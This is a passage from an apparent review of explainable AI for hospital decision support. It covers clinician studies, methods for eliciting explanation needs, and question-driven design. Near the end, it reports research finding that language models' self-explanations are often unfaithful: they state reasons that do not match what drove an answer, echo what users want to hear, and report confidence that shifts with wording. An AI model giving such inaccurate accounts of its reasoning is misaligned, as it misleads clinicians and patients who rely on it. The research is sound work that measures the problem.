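Seniors also worry about how explanations affect juniors. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of hospital staff's views. Some participants thought these systems would especially help less experienced doctors, while others feared that novices would follow the system's advice without thinking. Both groups could be right. A trainee needs support for appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A longer explanation may just make a wrong alert more convincing.

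### The Zurich intensive-care study

The most detailed comparison of what developers and end-users want comes from a 12-bed neurological intensive care unit at the University Hospital Zurich. In *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals*, Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023) followed the co-design of a tool, the DCIP, from October 2020 to December 2021. The tool was meant for patients with bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm, a weak spot in an artery. It estimated their risk of delayed cerebral ischaemia, in which part of the brain gets too little blood, over the next 48 hours.

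The combined model averaged the scores of two models. One used facts known on admission, such as age, diabetes and the severity of the bleed. The other used blood results that changed during the stay, such as white blood cells and creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. The developers trained the models on 143 patients, 48% of whom had developed the complication. In testing, the combined model's area under the curve was about 0.75, which means it would score a patient who went on to have the complication above one who didn't about three times in four. Clinicians therefore had good reason to check its predictions.

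The researchers collected evidence in three ways:

- **Survey:** 95 physicians and nurses, 89% of those approached, answered questions about an invented patient and about the planned tool before the design work began.
- **Focus group:** three clinicians and three developers spent 90 minutes discussing what an explanation would have to contain.
- **Interviews:** four were about explainable AI in general. In the other seven, clinicians talked aloud as they worked through a prototype.

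The paper's total of 112 participants is the sum of these figures, so someone who took part twice may count twice. Only four participants were developers: a data scientist, a designer and two software engineers.

Clinicians and developers agreed at the start that explanations were important, and clinicians' average intention to use the tool was 6.37 out of 7. In the focus group, the clinicians added that they had very little time. A physician who saw a raised score had to tell within minutes whether it made sense and whether to order an emergency scan.

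The developers then built a prototype with two displays of Shapley values. A bar chart showed how each fact from admission raised or lowered the risk. A heatmap showed the changing blood results, with a row for each measurement, time on the horizontal axis, and pink for a higher risk or blue for a lower one. Clinicians could zoom in, read exact numbers and add further measurements.

When clinicians used it, the agreement broke down. One senior physician understood the bar chart but had no use for the heatmap: "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician." Bienefeld and colleagues identified three differences behind this reaction.

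The developers and clinicians wanted explanations for different purposes. The developers thought clinicians "must be able to understand what the model is doing", and they used Shapley values to show this. The clinicians wanted to know whether the result was clinically plausible. The same physician pointed to a day when the score had been high and asked what the staff had done that day, whether they had scanned the patient, and whether the complication had occurred. The answers were in the patient's records, which clinicians had to open in a separate program.

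The developers and clinicians also disagreed about what counted as the truth. The developers relied on the data, from which the model had picked the most relevant factors. The clinicians considered this "only one piece of the puzzle", because the tool could not see, hear or touch the patient. If a patient could no longer move an arm, that might matter more than any blood result, but the model did not have that information. A junior physician suggested letting staff enter bedside findings, which would have meant adding inputs to the model.

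The developers hoped that machine learning would find unknown patterns, while the clinicians trusted results that fitted established medical knowledge. The junior physician accepted the bar for the severity of the bleed because its link with the complication was well known, but thought a high white blood cell count might be "just a random correlation". One clinician found it hard to trust a tool that kept pointing to creatinine without support in the literature, but added that if the machine was right, they would have discovered a new marker.

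A drawback of the clinicians' approach is that people who trust only what they already believe will gain little from a model that finds something new, and they may accept a wrong score because it looks familiar. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that tools should support both ways of working, by letting users explore new patterns in research and make quick checks against accepted knowledge at the bedside, but they did not test this idea.

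The study covers one tool in one hospital, and only seven clinicians tried the prototype in the interviews. Nobody measured whether any explanation improved a decision. The study's most useful finding for the proposal to start early is that the survey didn't reveal the disagreement. Everyone favoured explanations but meant different things by the word, which became clear only when they had a screen in front of them.

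### Why "what if?" can mislead

The senior physician in Zurich also asked whether giving mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure in the skull, would reduce the risk. A prototype could easily appear to answer this by letting the physician change an input and watch the score.

The problem, as with the sepsis scores, is that the model had learned only associations. If sicker patients tend to have both higher creatinine and more complications, entering a lower creatinine value will lower the score, but treating this patient's kidneys may leave the danger to the brain unchanged. Bienefeld and colleagues limited their use of "what if?" questions for this reason and recommend causal models for the future. Causal models need reliable information or assumptions about what treatments do, so a team would have to know early that physicians will ask about treatment.

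Clinicians elsewhere have made the mistake that the Zurich team feared. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany three explanations of a score for the risk that a patient's heart failure would suddenly worsen. One was a table of counterfactual examples, in which changes to blood values lowered the score. A cardiologist concluded that the table "shows which therapeutic paths we should pursue". Another warned that someone might give a blood transfusion just to raise the haemoglobin value. Six of the 15 also misread the separate examples as one patient's values over time.

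Leaving out counterfactuals would not solve the problem. One cardiologist in the same study said they would use the chart of Shapley values when deciding on medication doses, although the chart contains no more information about the effects of treatment than the table does.

### What other hospital staff wanted

Van Dort and colleagues' review of 16 studies includes both the Zurich study and the interviews about TREWS, the sepsis alert, so it partly repeats their findings, but it also shows that those findings were not unusual. Staff wanted explanations mainly to check an output in nine studies, and wanted information they could act on in eight. Participants in some studies asked to see the factors that treatment could change, and one objected to seeing a history of high blood pressure: "You're not going to be able to do anything about that." Most of the models were not designed to guide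 treatment, so this common wish raises the problem with mannitol again.

Opinions differed on how much staff needed to know about the model itself. In two studies, one of them from Zurich, participants cared about the output and not the model. In two others, some participants wanted to know how the model worked in general. In one of these, they were mainly people who already knew something about predictive modelling.

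Staff in four studies had trouble reading charts or values from SHAP, a common method for estimating Shapley values. In the German study, 12 of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP chart first, but they saw a different kind of display. It was a bar chart of seven familiar blood values, much closer to the chart that made sense to the physician in Zurich than to the heatmap. The interviewers also briefly explained how to read it, and participants had only three options to choose from.

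The content may have mattered as much as the format. The German chart gave the most weight to NT-proBNP, a standard marker of heart failure, and ten participants said the explanation agreed with their own judgement. In Zurich, the heatmap kept highlighting measurements that physicians did not associate with the complication. But ten participants found that the third German explanation, a simple rule based on two blood values, added little, and one said, "I already knew that." Clinicians apparently want an explanation that fits what they know and still adds something, which is hard to specify without showing them examples.

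Rahman and colleagues tested a different difficulty, that two explanation methods can disagree about the same alert. They showed participants two patients who had deteriorated. For one patient, the first method's main factor matched the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's alarm, but none of the second method's factors did. This didn't greatly trouble participants, because an accurate alert mattered more to them than a good explanation and they would examine the patient in any case. But every alert they saw was correct, so the study doesn't show whether a plausible explanation would have led them to accept a false one.

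Extra information can confuse users. In one study in the review, a tool calculated a severity score from a chest X-ray and showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results beside it. Physicians wrongly assumed that the score included them. Clinicians in Zurich had wanted this kind of context next to the output, but a team that provides it also has to make clear what the model did not use.

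Van Dort and colleagues reviewed studies of hospital staff, so their review covers patients only through what staff said about them. In three studies, staff thought explanations could help them discuss risks with patients. In another, dietitians who were already using a tool that predicts malnutrition said they did not mention the score to their patients.

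## How to collect explanation needs before a system exists

The main objection to discussing explanations early is that people cannot say what they will need explained in a system they have never used. Most people want an explanation when something in a system confuses or frustrates them, which can't happen before the system exists. *On the Pulse of Requirements Elicitation* (Deters, Droste and Schneider, 2024) calls it "unreasonable" to ask future users where and when they will run into such problems.

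Even people who know a system find it hard to decide what it should explain. For *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, eight engineers and researchers at Daimler Truck tried to work this out for Active Side Guard Assist, a driver-assistance feature. Three used interviews, three brainstormed and two analysed tasks. The brainstormers drifted towards more familiar topics, and the pair analysing tasks struggled to say where in a task an explanation belonged. Truck drivers might have remembered particular warnings that had puzzled them, but none took part as users.

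### Why a direct question can mislead

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say about an imagined situation and what they do in a real one. The term comes from economics, where researchers compare what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) report in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* that earlier meta-analyses estimated the distortion at a factor of 1.2 to 3.13. Experiments on health choices often found hardly any bias, while those on consumer goods and transport often found a lot.

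These figures concern money, so they don't measure how inaccurate people's answers about explanations would be. Two other findings in the review may apply to explanations. In one pair of experiments, people's hypothetical answers were biased when the money went to a wildlife campaign but not when it bought a voucher, possibly because people like to think of themselves as generous. Asking for transparency may also make people feel good about themselves. People also answered more truthfully when they believed their answers could influence a policy, so a design team might get better answers by telling nurses which decision depends on their answers.

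When a designer offers a particular explanation, for example by asking "Would you like to know why the alert appeared?", most people will say yes because there seems to be no downside. Researchers call this the why-not mentality. Unnecessary explanations can later take up attention, add to stress or make the screen harder to use.

According to *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025), offering people specific explanations encourages them to accept them all, but asking an open question leaves them to guess what they would need. In an earlier study, members of the same group tried to avoid both problems by making explanations available at every point in a program and recording which ones people opened. Opening an explanation takes some effort, so it is better evidence of a need than a yes in a questionnaire. However, this method requires an existing program and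 a written explanation for every part of it.

Deters, Droste and Schneider tried to identify explanation needs without asking users. Nine people wore a watch with biometric sensors while they did tasks in Microsoft Excel. Three tasks were meant to confuse them: rotating text by 45 degrees, making a chart that would not match the picture in the instructions, and creating a "pivot table" without being told what that was. The researchers then looked for signs of confusion in the screen recordings, such as long pauses, and compared them with the watch data.

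Heart rate and skin temperature weren't useful. Unusual readings in blood volume pulse, which tracks changes in blood flow, were false alarms 73% of the time. For peaks in skin conductance, which rises with stress, the false alarm rate was only 32%. But in the first two tasks, skin conductance peaked on only five of the 12 occasions when someone needed an explanation, and four of the nine people had no peaks. The pivot table caused no visible confusion, so the recordings may have missed some needs too.

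The researchers think skin conductance could still be useful if many users' readings peaked at the same point in a program. But even a perfect signal would show only that someone was confused, not what they wanted explained, and collecting it would require a working system or a convincing imitation of one.

### A classification of explanation needs

Another approach is to ask people about software they have already used. Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, asked 84 adults about the three programs they had used most recently. They asked what had confused or frustrated people and what questions they had, rather than whether they wanted explanations, and then picked out the explanation needs from the answers. They found 315 needs and sorted them into five categories. The hospital questions in the last column are invented.

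| Category | Share of needs | Example from the survey | Possible question about a hospital alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 50.5% | How to sort emails into folders automatically | How do I pause the alert until the blood test is back? |
| System behaviour | 30.2% | Why the events in a shared calendar would not open | Why did the alert disappear? |
| Domain knowledge | 8.6% | What "experimental sharpening" means | What counts as organ dysfunction here? |
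| Privacy and security | 7.3% | Which personal data the program stores | Who can see that I dismissed an alert? |
| User interface | 3.5% | Why some functions moved after an update | Why is the confirm button somewhere else today? |

The first four categories have 11 subcategories in total. One of these, "algorithm", covers the kind of explanation that most XAI research is about, but it accounted for only 15 of the 315 needs. The low count is less surprising given that people mostly named messaging apps, email, office programs, streaming services and websites. The percentages are therefore little help in predicting what physicians would ask about a risk score.

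The classification is more useful as a checklist, because it can help people think of subjects they would otherwise miss. It may need additions for AI systems. For example, the emergency physician asked about the patients used to validate TREWS, and this question about the evidence behind the model does not clearly fit any of the five categories.

### Interviews, focus groups and a survey compared

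In *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) used the classification to compare three ways of collecting explanation needs for web-based personnel software already in use at a large German IT consultancy. Two focus groups of six people met in person, 18 people gave online interviews, and 188 gave usable answers to an online survey.

One focus group and nine of the interviewees saw the classification at the start. The others first answered open questions, then saw the classification and added anything it brought to mind. The survey used only this second order. In the table, "open questions only" refers to the first part of those sessions, so it covers the same people as "open questions, then classification". Distinct needs exclude repeats.

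| Method | People | Distinct needs | Needs per person | Staff hours | Needs per staff hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus group, open questions only | 6 | 19 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Focus group, classification first | 6 | 23 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Focus group, open questions, then classification | 6 | 27 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Interviews, open questions only | 9 | 96 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 12.7 |
| Interviews, classification first | 9 | 105 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
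| Interviews, open questions, then classification | 9 | 133 | 14.8 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Survey, open questions only | 188 | 327 | 1.7 | 35.4 | 9.2 |
| Survey, open questions, then classification | 188 | 364 | 1.9 | 39.0 | 9.3 |

The last column shows the number of distinct needs divided by staff hours. The published table shows the same rates in hours and minutes, so 12.7 appears there as 12:42.

Interviews produced the most needs per person and per hour, and they produced more when open questions came before the classification. People interviewed in that order averaged 14.8 needs each, compared with 11.7 for those who saw the classification first. Both groups spent about 20 minutes on collecting needs, so time spent on that part doesn't explain the difference. But the groups were made up of different people, nine in each, and Obaidi and colleagues ran no significance tests.

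None of the nine interviewees who began with open questions mentioned privacy or security until they saw the classification, and then they came up with three such needs. In the survey, the number of such needs rose from one to four. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a team that relies on open questions alone may hear little about privacy.

The table makes the survey look better than it was, because the staff hours cover only the 188 people who gave usable answers. Of the 895 people who started the survey, 277 finished, and 89 of those gave no usable answer. But a count of distinct needs leaves out repetition, which can help a team set priorities. One need came up 17 times, and nine interviews could not have shown that so many people shared it.

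The three methods also found largely different needs. When the classification was shown second, 336 needs came only from the survey, 105 only from the interviews, and 25 from both. Some difference is expected when different people answer. One engineer also did most of the sorting, and nobody checked whether someone else would have sorted the needs the same way. Some entries were not really explanation needs. For example, 16 of the 133 from the interviews were in a category for missing features.

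Focus groups score worst, but counting needs understates their value. Six people share one conversation, so each has less time to speak. More importantly, groups are mainly useful for reconciling different views. If a nurse and a physician discover that they mean different things by "explanation" and agree on one meaning, that adds at most one need to the total. A few people can also dominate a group, as happened in the brainstorming at Daimler Truck. The comparison included only two groups, one of them made up of colleagues who knew each other well, so it can't show how much the results depended on who took part.

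The bigger limitation for a team planning an AI system is the software studied. It managed personnel records, and Obaidi and colleagues warn that explanation needs may differ for AI. The participants also already had the program and used it for a few minutes during the session. The comparison is good evidence about how to ask people about software they know, but it doesn't resolve the objection about systems they have never seen.

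### Reading a description of the system

*How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* comes closer to showing how to collect explanation needs before a system exists. A use case table describes a task step by step: what starts it, what the user does, how the system responds, and what happens when something goes wrong. Software teams often write these tables before building anything, so future users could read them before there is a prototype.

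Burgath and colleagues gave 12 of these descriptions to 13 employees of a German electricity grid operator. Six covered Envilio, a grid-design program the company had recently introduced, and six covered Microsoft Teams, which everyone there already used. The employees read the steps on a screen and typed what they wanted explained into a box beside each step. In 40 to 50 minutes, they listed 153 needs, 105 for Envilio and 48 for Teams, even though the Envilio descriptions had slightly fewer steps.

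The difference is encouraging because it suggests that people can think of many questions about a program they hardly know. It might also be due to Envilio being a specialist tool, while Teams is meant for almost anyone.

The grid employees produced about 12 needs each. In the closest comparison, the IT consultancy interviews in which people also saw the classification first, interviewees named about 12 needs each, counting repeats. The interviews were shorter, but each also took an interviewer's time. If the grid employees took 45 minutes on average, they produced about 16 needs per staff hour, compared with about 10.5 in the interviews. This comparison leaves out the time needed to write the descriptions, though many projects would write them anyway.

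The form of the description influenced what people asked. The most explanation needs concerned system behaviour (67), followed by interaction (52), the reverse of the order in the survey by Droste and colleagues. Many steps describe what the system does, which invites readers to ask why. Only one need concerned the user interface, which readers couldn't see.

The method has not yet been tested on an unbuilt system, since both programs already existed. Employees could picture Teams as they read, and the researchers could base their descriptions on finished software. At the start of a real project, the steps would be guesses and some would change. No one checked whether the needs people wrote down would arise when they used the program. Burgath and colleagues plan to try the method in a live project and to compare it with prototypes.

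Older usability research suggests what that comparison might find. Hornbæk and colleagues had experts look for usability problems in use cases, and compared the results with a test in which people used the software while talking aloud. Of the types of problem found, 42% came only from the use cases, 34% only from the test, and 24% from both. Users might never notice some of the problems found only in the use cases. If explanation needs follow a similar pattern, reading a description would usefully supplement a prototype but could not replace it.

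### When people need to see something

The objection is stronger for some needs than for others. A nurse can say what she checks now, whom she has to convince before treatment starts, or which of the old system's warnings made no sense to her without seeing a new sepsis alert. Her answers come from experience, so hypothetical bias is less of a worry, although she can still misremember. They are also relevant to early decisions about data and records. Interviews suit these questions because the interviewer can ask what happened next.

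People need something more specific to react to when they answer questions about a future system. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), interviewers spoke to 10 intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto for 45 to 60 minutes each. They first asked what each clinician understood by "explainability" and then introduced an example of a prediction tool. For the emergency staff, the example tool used triage reports to predict how urgent a patient's case was. As with the classification, the order matters because people who see an example first may not think much beyond it.

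Once a team has a rough plan for how the system will fit into the work, it can write the plan as a series of steps for future users to read. For an AI system, the steps should include failures, such as an alert for a patient who turns out to be well. If the steps cover only cases where everything works, readers have little reason to ask how often the system is wrong. A survey is more useful after users have read the steps, when the team can ask how many people share the needs those readers raised. A group discussion is more useful when nurses and physicians want different things.

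None of these methods can show whether people understand a chart, have time to read it during a shift, or change their minds when a result surprises them. Finding that out requires a mock-up or a working system. At the Zurich hospital, clinicians and developers discovered how much they disagreed only when they had a prototype in front of them.

In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem and colleagues followed a team in Trondheim, Norway, for 18 months as it developed an AI system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team had tried to explain the finished model with explainable AI methods, but the results didn't satisfy clinicians. It then built an application and tried it with three clinicians and nine infants. For each infant, the clinicians saw the prediction after they had decided on further treatment. They then discussed it with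 the team, which used their comments to choose what to work on before the next infant arrived. A simple graph of the predictions was effective because clinicians could compare it with their own assessment.

That process worked, but it began after the team had trained and tested the model. A working system is the best way to find out what people need, but by the time one exists, teams have usually made the decisions that are hardest to reverse.

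A mock-up can reduce hypothetical bias, and it doesn't need a trained model. Designers can draw the screen and fill it with invented results for past patients, or have a colleague in another room supply the system's answers while a physician uses it. Some of the results should be wrong, so that the team also learns what people need in order to notice a mistake. A mock-up is worth making when the choice of model or data depends on what the team learns, for example when it is choosing between a neural network with attributions and a simpler model that physicians can follow. Some hypothetical bias will remain, because no patient is at risk and the physician has no other patients waiting.

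The team can watch what people do with the mock-up as well as ask them about it. Deters and colleagues asked 66 people what they had done when they needed an explanation, and the most common answer was moving back and forth through the program in search of something. Of 99 needs about how to operate a program, 82 came with a behaviour that software could in principle detect, though nobody has yet tested how reliably. Only one in 11 privacy and security needs came with such a behaviour, so the team would still have to ask about those directly.

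## Turning users' questions into explanations the system can give

A list of explanation needs doesn't tell a design team what to build. "Why is this patient at risk?" could lead to a bar chart, a similar past case or a sentence about blood pressure, and a designer may not know which of these the engineers can produce. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, propose four steps for getting from questions to a screen:

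1. Designers interview users. They first establish what the system is for, then ask what it would have to answer to be useful and trustworthy. For each question, they ask why the person wants to know and what a good answer would look like.
2. Designers group similar questions and rank the groups, by counting the questions or by a team vote. They separately group users' reasons into a short list of requirements. The rest of the product team can join in.
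3. Designers and AI engineers match the most important groups with techniques that could answer them.
4. Designers and engineers draft a screen, check it against the requirements and revise it, preferably with feedback from users.

Users have a guaranteed role only in step 1. They supply the questions and may comment on the result, but other people decide which questions matter most and what counts as an answer, so the process falls short of participatory design. A team could involve users more by inviting a few of them to the ranking and matching meetings.

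Asking users why they want to know something is worth the extra time because their reason can determine what a useful answer contains. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, spoke to a designer of supply-chain software whose users wanted to know why the system expected a delivery to be late. They could do nothing if the cause was the weather, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem.

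### Nine types of question

The process includes a bank of 50 questions in nine types to help with the grouping and matching. The bank is based on the 2020 study, in which Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers who worked on 16 AI products at IBM. They first surveyed explanation techniques and wrote questions that the techniques could answer. They then showed the designers these questions on cards and asked which ones users had raised.

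The table lists the nine types, with invented example questions about a system that estimates a patient's risk of an unplanned hospital stay.

| Type of question | Example | Matching technique |
|---|---|---|
| How the model works overall | What does the system usually look at? | A ranking of inputs across all patients, or a simple decision tree that approximates the model |
| Why | Why is this patient high-risk? | Feature attribution, or similar patients with the same rating |
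| Why not | Why isn't she rated low-risk, like her neighbour? | The features that separate her from a low rating, or a typical low-risk patient |
| How to get another result | What would bring her rating down? | A counterfactual explanation |
| How to keep this result | How much could her weight change without altering the rating? | A rule or range of values within which the rating stays the same |
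| What if | What happens to the score if she is ten years older? | Running the model again with the changed input, or a plot of the score against age |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Test results, and a measure of uncertainty for each prediction |
| Data | Which patients did it learn from? | A data sheet describing the source, size and gaps of the training data |
| Output | What does "high risk" mean, and what should I do with it? | A written description of the system's scope and intended use |

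The last three types need testing and documentation more than an explanation algorithm. The others are easy to confuse. For example, one designer worked on a tool for managing sales stock. An attribution method could report that a garment wouldn't sell because it was boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would sell better, which is a "what if" question.

The bank has gaps because of how it was built. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 46 did not fit the nine types. Almost half of those 46 were too specific to one product to be useful elsewhere. The rest included questions about how the system changes over time, what a term means and what happened to other people who used it. Liao and colleagues added these to the bank under "others", but they point out that all the questions came from designers, not directly from end-users.

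The 2021 process lets a team with little access to users treat the question bank as a checklist and even pick the relevant questions itself. This is quick, but the team is then guessing what users want, aided by other designers' recollections.

### The process in a hospital

Liao and colleagues tried the process in 2020 with a team that was building a system to predict adverse events, such as unplanned hospital stays, for a large hospital. Nine doctors and research nurses took part, five from the hospital and four from the technology company. In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, they described how they already judged risk and prevented such events. They then imagined how AI might help, and the interviewers asked what they would want to know about the AI only after they had done so.

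The participants asked 54 questions, between three and 12 each. The one who asked 12, known as P1, came from the company and had worked with AI extensively. The researchers classified her questions, paraphrased here, as follows:

| Type | P1's questions |
|---|---|
| Output | What is the patient's risk, and what could the outcomes be? |
| Why | Why this risk? Is it because, for example, the patient hasn't taken a drug as prescribed? What are the main risk factors? What should I worry about? |
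| How to get another result | Can I adjust this patient's care? What did staff do for similar patients who did well? |
| How to keep this result | What happened to similar patients who did badly? |
| How the model works overall | Which algorithm makes the predictions? Why that one? |
| Data | What are the demographics of the patients in the training data? Which medical conditions do they have? |

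Some of these labels change the meaning of the question. P1 wanted to know how to care for a patient. If her question is labeled "how to get another result", the matching technique finds inputs that would lower the score. As with the Zurich physician who asked about mannitol, the score could fall without the patient getting better. Answering her question about patients who did badly requires their histories, but the technique matched to it gives a range of values that leaves the prediction unchanged.

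All nine participants asked why a patient was at risk, six asked how to reduce the risk, five asked about the training data and four asked about performance. The team ranked the types of question by how many questions each received and made these four its priorities. The 2020 interviews would have suggested a different list, because the designers mentioned only three questions about changing a result or an input and repeatedly put performance last. Hospital staff may differ from the users of business software, but the contrast is a good reason to ask users directly.

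Ranking by count also introduces a bias, because participants with more experience of AI asked more questions and covered more subjects. P1 alone asked 22% of the questions, as many as four people with three questions each. Counting people instead of questions would limit the influence of one expert, but it wouldn't reveal a question that nobody knew to ask. A nurse who has never heard of training data won't ask about it, even though a model trained on the wrong patients could mislead her. Showing people the nine types after they have asked their own questions might help, as the classification of needs did in the interviews at the German IT consultancy.

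From the participants' reasons, the researchers drew five requirements. The explanations should help staff to:

- discover something about the patient that wasn't obvious
- choose the next steps in the patient's care
- decide whether the patient needs more of their time
- judge how reliable a prediction is
- feel more confident about using the system

Confidence is a risky target when the prediction is poor.

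The team had already chosen a neural network for its performance before the matching meetings, so it could use only post-hoc techniques. To answer "why" questions, it used a feature attribution method for which it had code from an earlier project. To answer questions about data, it planned a pop-up window showing the source and size of the training data, the patients' demographics and the common kinds of missing data.

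Participants also asked which patients the model handled worse, which was harder to answer. The engineers could have described its limitations in general terms, but they doubted that such descriptions would be useful or apply widely. The team decided instead to show the model's uncertainty beside each prediction. This helps with a single patient but doesn't tell staff which groups of patients the model handles worse. A model can report low uncertainty and still be wrong about a group that was rare in its training data, and staff would learn this only from test results for that group.

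To show how to lower a patient's risk, the team used an algorithm that finds the input changes with the largest effect on the prediction. The first draft listed factors such as a past emergency visit and a mood disorder, and how much removing each would reduce the score. But nobody can undo an emergency visit, and one participant had already said that suggestions must be practical: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July."

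The engineers then stopped the algorithm from suggesting factors that nobody could change. Medical experts helped the team link the remaining factors to outside guidance. "Pneumonia risk" linked to information about a vaccine and a link to order it, and "smoking" linked to programmes for quitting. This guidance was probably the most useful part of the screen, and it came from medical knowledge that the explanation algorithm could not have supplied.

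The case shows that the process can expose a poor explanation before release. It is weak evidence that the process works better than others, because there was no comparison and the final system and last round of user research are confidential. The 21 practitioners who helped develop the process all worked for the same company.

### When a language model explains itself

Liao and colleagues wrote the matching guide for models that predict or classify, and they warned that other systems would raise other questions. Some of the guide's techniques are also hard to apply to language models. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the common attribution methods LIME and SHAP take too much computation to be practical for models with billions of parameters.

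Asking the model why it gave an answer takes much less effort. The reply, called a self-explanation, is usually fluent and easy to follow. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to doubt that it is faithful. The model generates the explanation in the same way as the answer, without access to information about how it produced the answer. Asking for an explanation can itself change the answer. Models also tend to agree with users, so the stated reason may be one the user would like to hear.

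In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), small open models answered a question by choosing among several candidates with short profiles, then said which candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile actually contained the fact the model said was missing.

Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one case, a model's stated reason for ruling out a film was that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change the choice, so the stated reason seems to have mattered on this item.

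The results were mixed. In a run with three models and four candidates per question, Rastogi compared adding the missing fact with adding an irrelevant sentence on 387 items. Among the items where only one of the two moved the choice to the edited candidate, the missing fact did so about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. The effect was not statistically significant with six candidates or with three other models. The strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more often when added to the rejected candidate's profile than to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned, which is unrelated to the stated reason.

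*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models predicted a language model's behaviour better when they were given its self-explanations. This held for every model tested, and for the best-performing ones the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Self-explanations therefore carry information about a model's behaviour, and a developer who reads hundreds of them may learn a lot. But a patient who sees only one cannot tell whether it is faithful.

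A self-explanation is easier to check when it includes a change that would have produced a different answer, because a developer can make that change and run the model again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this check to test the faithfulness of explanations from ten open models, and also measures how small the proposed changes are. A hospital could run the same check before showing such an explanation to staff, ideally several times, because a language model may answer the same question differently on each run.

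A statement such as "I'm uncertain" is harder to check. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), changing the wording changed what models reported about their own state, even though that state stayed the same. A design team therefore shouldn't use a model's stated confidence to answer a question about performance unless tests have shown that it matches how often the model is right.

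### Explaining what an agent did

An AI agent uses a language model to plan and carry out a task over many steps, often with tools such as a search engine or a calendar. When a user asks "why this result?", the answer may lie in a decision several steps earlier. Suppose an agent books check-ups for patients leaving hospital. It misreads a discharge date, searches the wrong month and books the earliest slot it finds there. An explanation of the final step would correctly state that this was the earliest slot in the search, but it would not help the patient find the mistake.

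*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that Shapley values cannot divide credit or blame among the parts of an agentic system. The method compares results with and without each part, but an agent usually fails completely if a part is missing. If a booking needs both a planner and a calendar tool, success is 0 with either one alone and 1 with both. Each part then gets a share of 0.5, which doesn't show which one to fix. Zhu and colleagues call for records that trace an error through the whole sequence of steps, and report that few systems in use keep detailed ones.

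Users of agents need to know some things that the nine types hardly cover. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, propose three kinds of explanation: what the agent did and in what order, what it assumed or was unsure of, and how several agents divided the work and settled disagreements. The third kind matters because people may take agreement between agents as confirmation, even though the agents may all have relied on the same faulty source.

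The timing of an explanation matters more when an agent takes actions than when a system makes a single prediction. A patient can easily correct a wrong date if the agent shows its plan before booking. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) lists previews of the next step, reviews of past actions and confirmation of risky ones among the choices designers face.

Explanations can also show too much. Jang and Sundar criticise ChatGPT's agent mode for displaying more steps than users can review, which may make users less inclined to check. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), which studied the difficulties people have with agents, recommends showing milestones, collapsing routine actions, and providing a version history so that users can reverse a particular change. Jang and Sundar propose letting users choose which explanations they see and when, but their paper argues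 for this without testing it.

### Rewriting one explanation for several readers

Physicians, patients and developers want different things from an explanation, so a team might compute one explanation and have a language model rewrite it for each of them. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) built a system called XstrAI that does this for predictions of diabetes and stroke, described in *Who Are You Explaining To?*. It starts from a fixed set of SHAP values. One language model plans the text for a clinician, a patient or a data scientist, another writes it, and a third checks it and can send it back up to twice.

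The checks are necessary. In one stroke case, the draft explanation for the patient listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had pushed the score toward a negative one. The checking model flagged the error for revision.

Even after such checks, the patient versions were less faithful. Another language model compared the finished texts with the SHAP values. The direction of each factor's effect matched in nearly all cases for clinicians and data scientists, but in only about 70% for patients. Agreement on the order of the factors was 0.99 for the first two groups and 0.79 for patients.

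The change of order was partly deliberate. XstrAI moved factors that patients might be able to change, such as body mass index, towards the top and moved others, such as age, down. This may be kind to patients, but they could assume that the first factor influenced the model most, or that losing weight would reduce their risk by a known amount. A heading such as "Things you could discuss with your doctor" would at least make clear that the list doesn't rank factors by their influence on the model.

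Explanations can be written in plain language without losing this much accuracy. When Musicco and colleagues simply told a language model to write for a patient, the direction of the effects matched about 99% of the time. Yet three other language models preferred the XstrAI version for patients to the best of these simpler texts an estimated 84% of the time. A team that chose its wording by such preferences could end up with the less faithful text. The survey of human readers can't establish whether people share this preference, because it covered only XstrAI's texts and had five people in each group. The "patients" were lay volunteers, who gave the texts 4.2 out of 5 for being understandable and 3.0 for increasing their trust.

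### What a design team can promise

For language models and agents, the safest answers come from sources that don't depend on the model's description of itself. The table lists what a team could offer for some likely questions.

| Question | What can answer it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Where does this statement come from? | A link to the passage in the source, which the reader can check | Whether the model used that passage |
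| What did the agent do, and what did it change? | A record that the software makes automatically at each step | Why the agent chose those steps |
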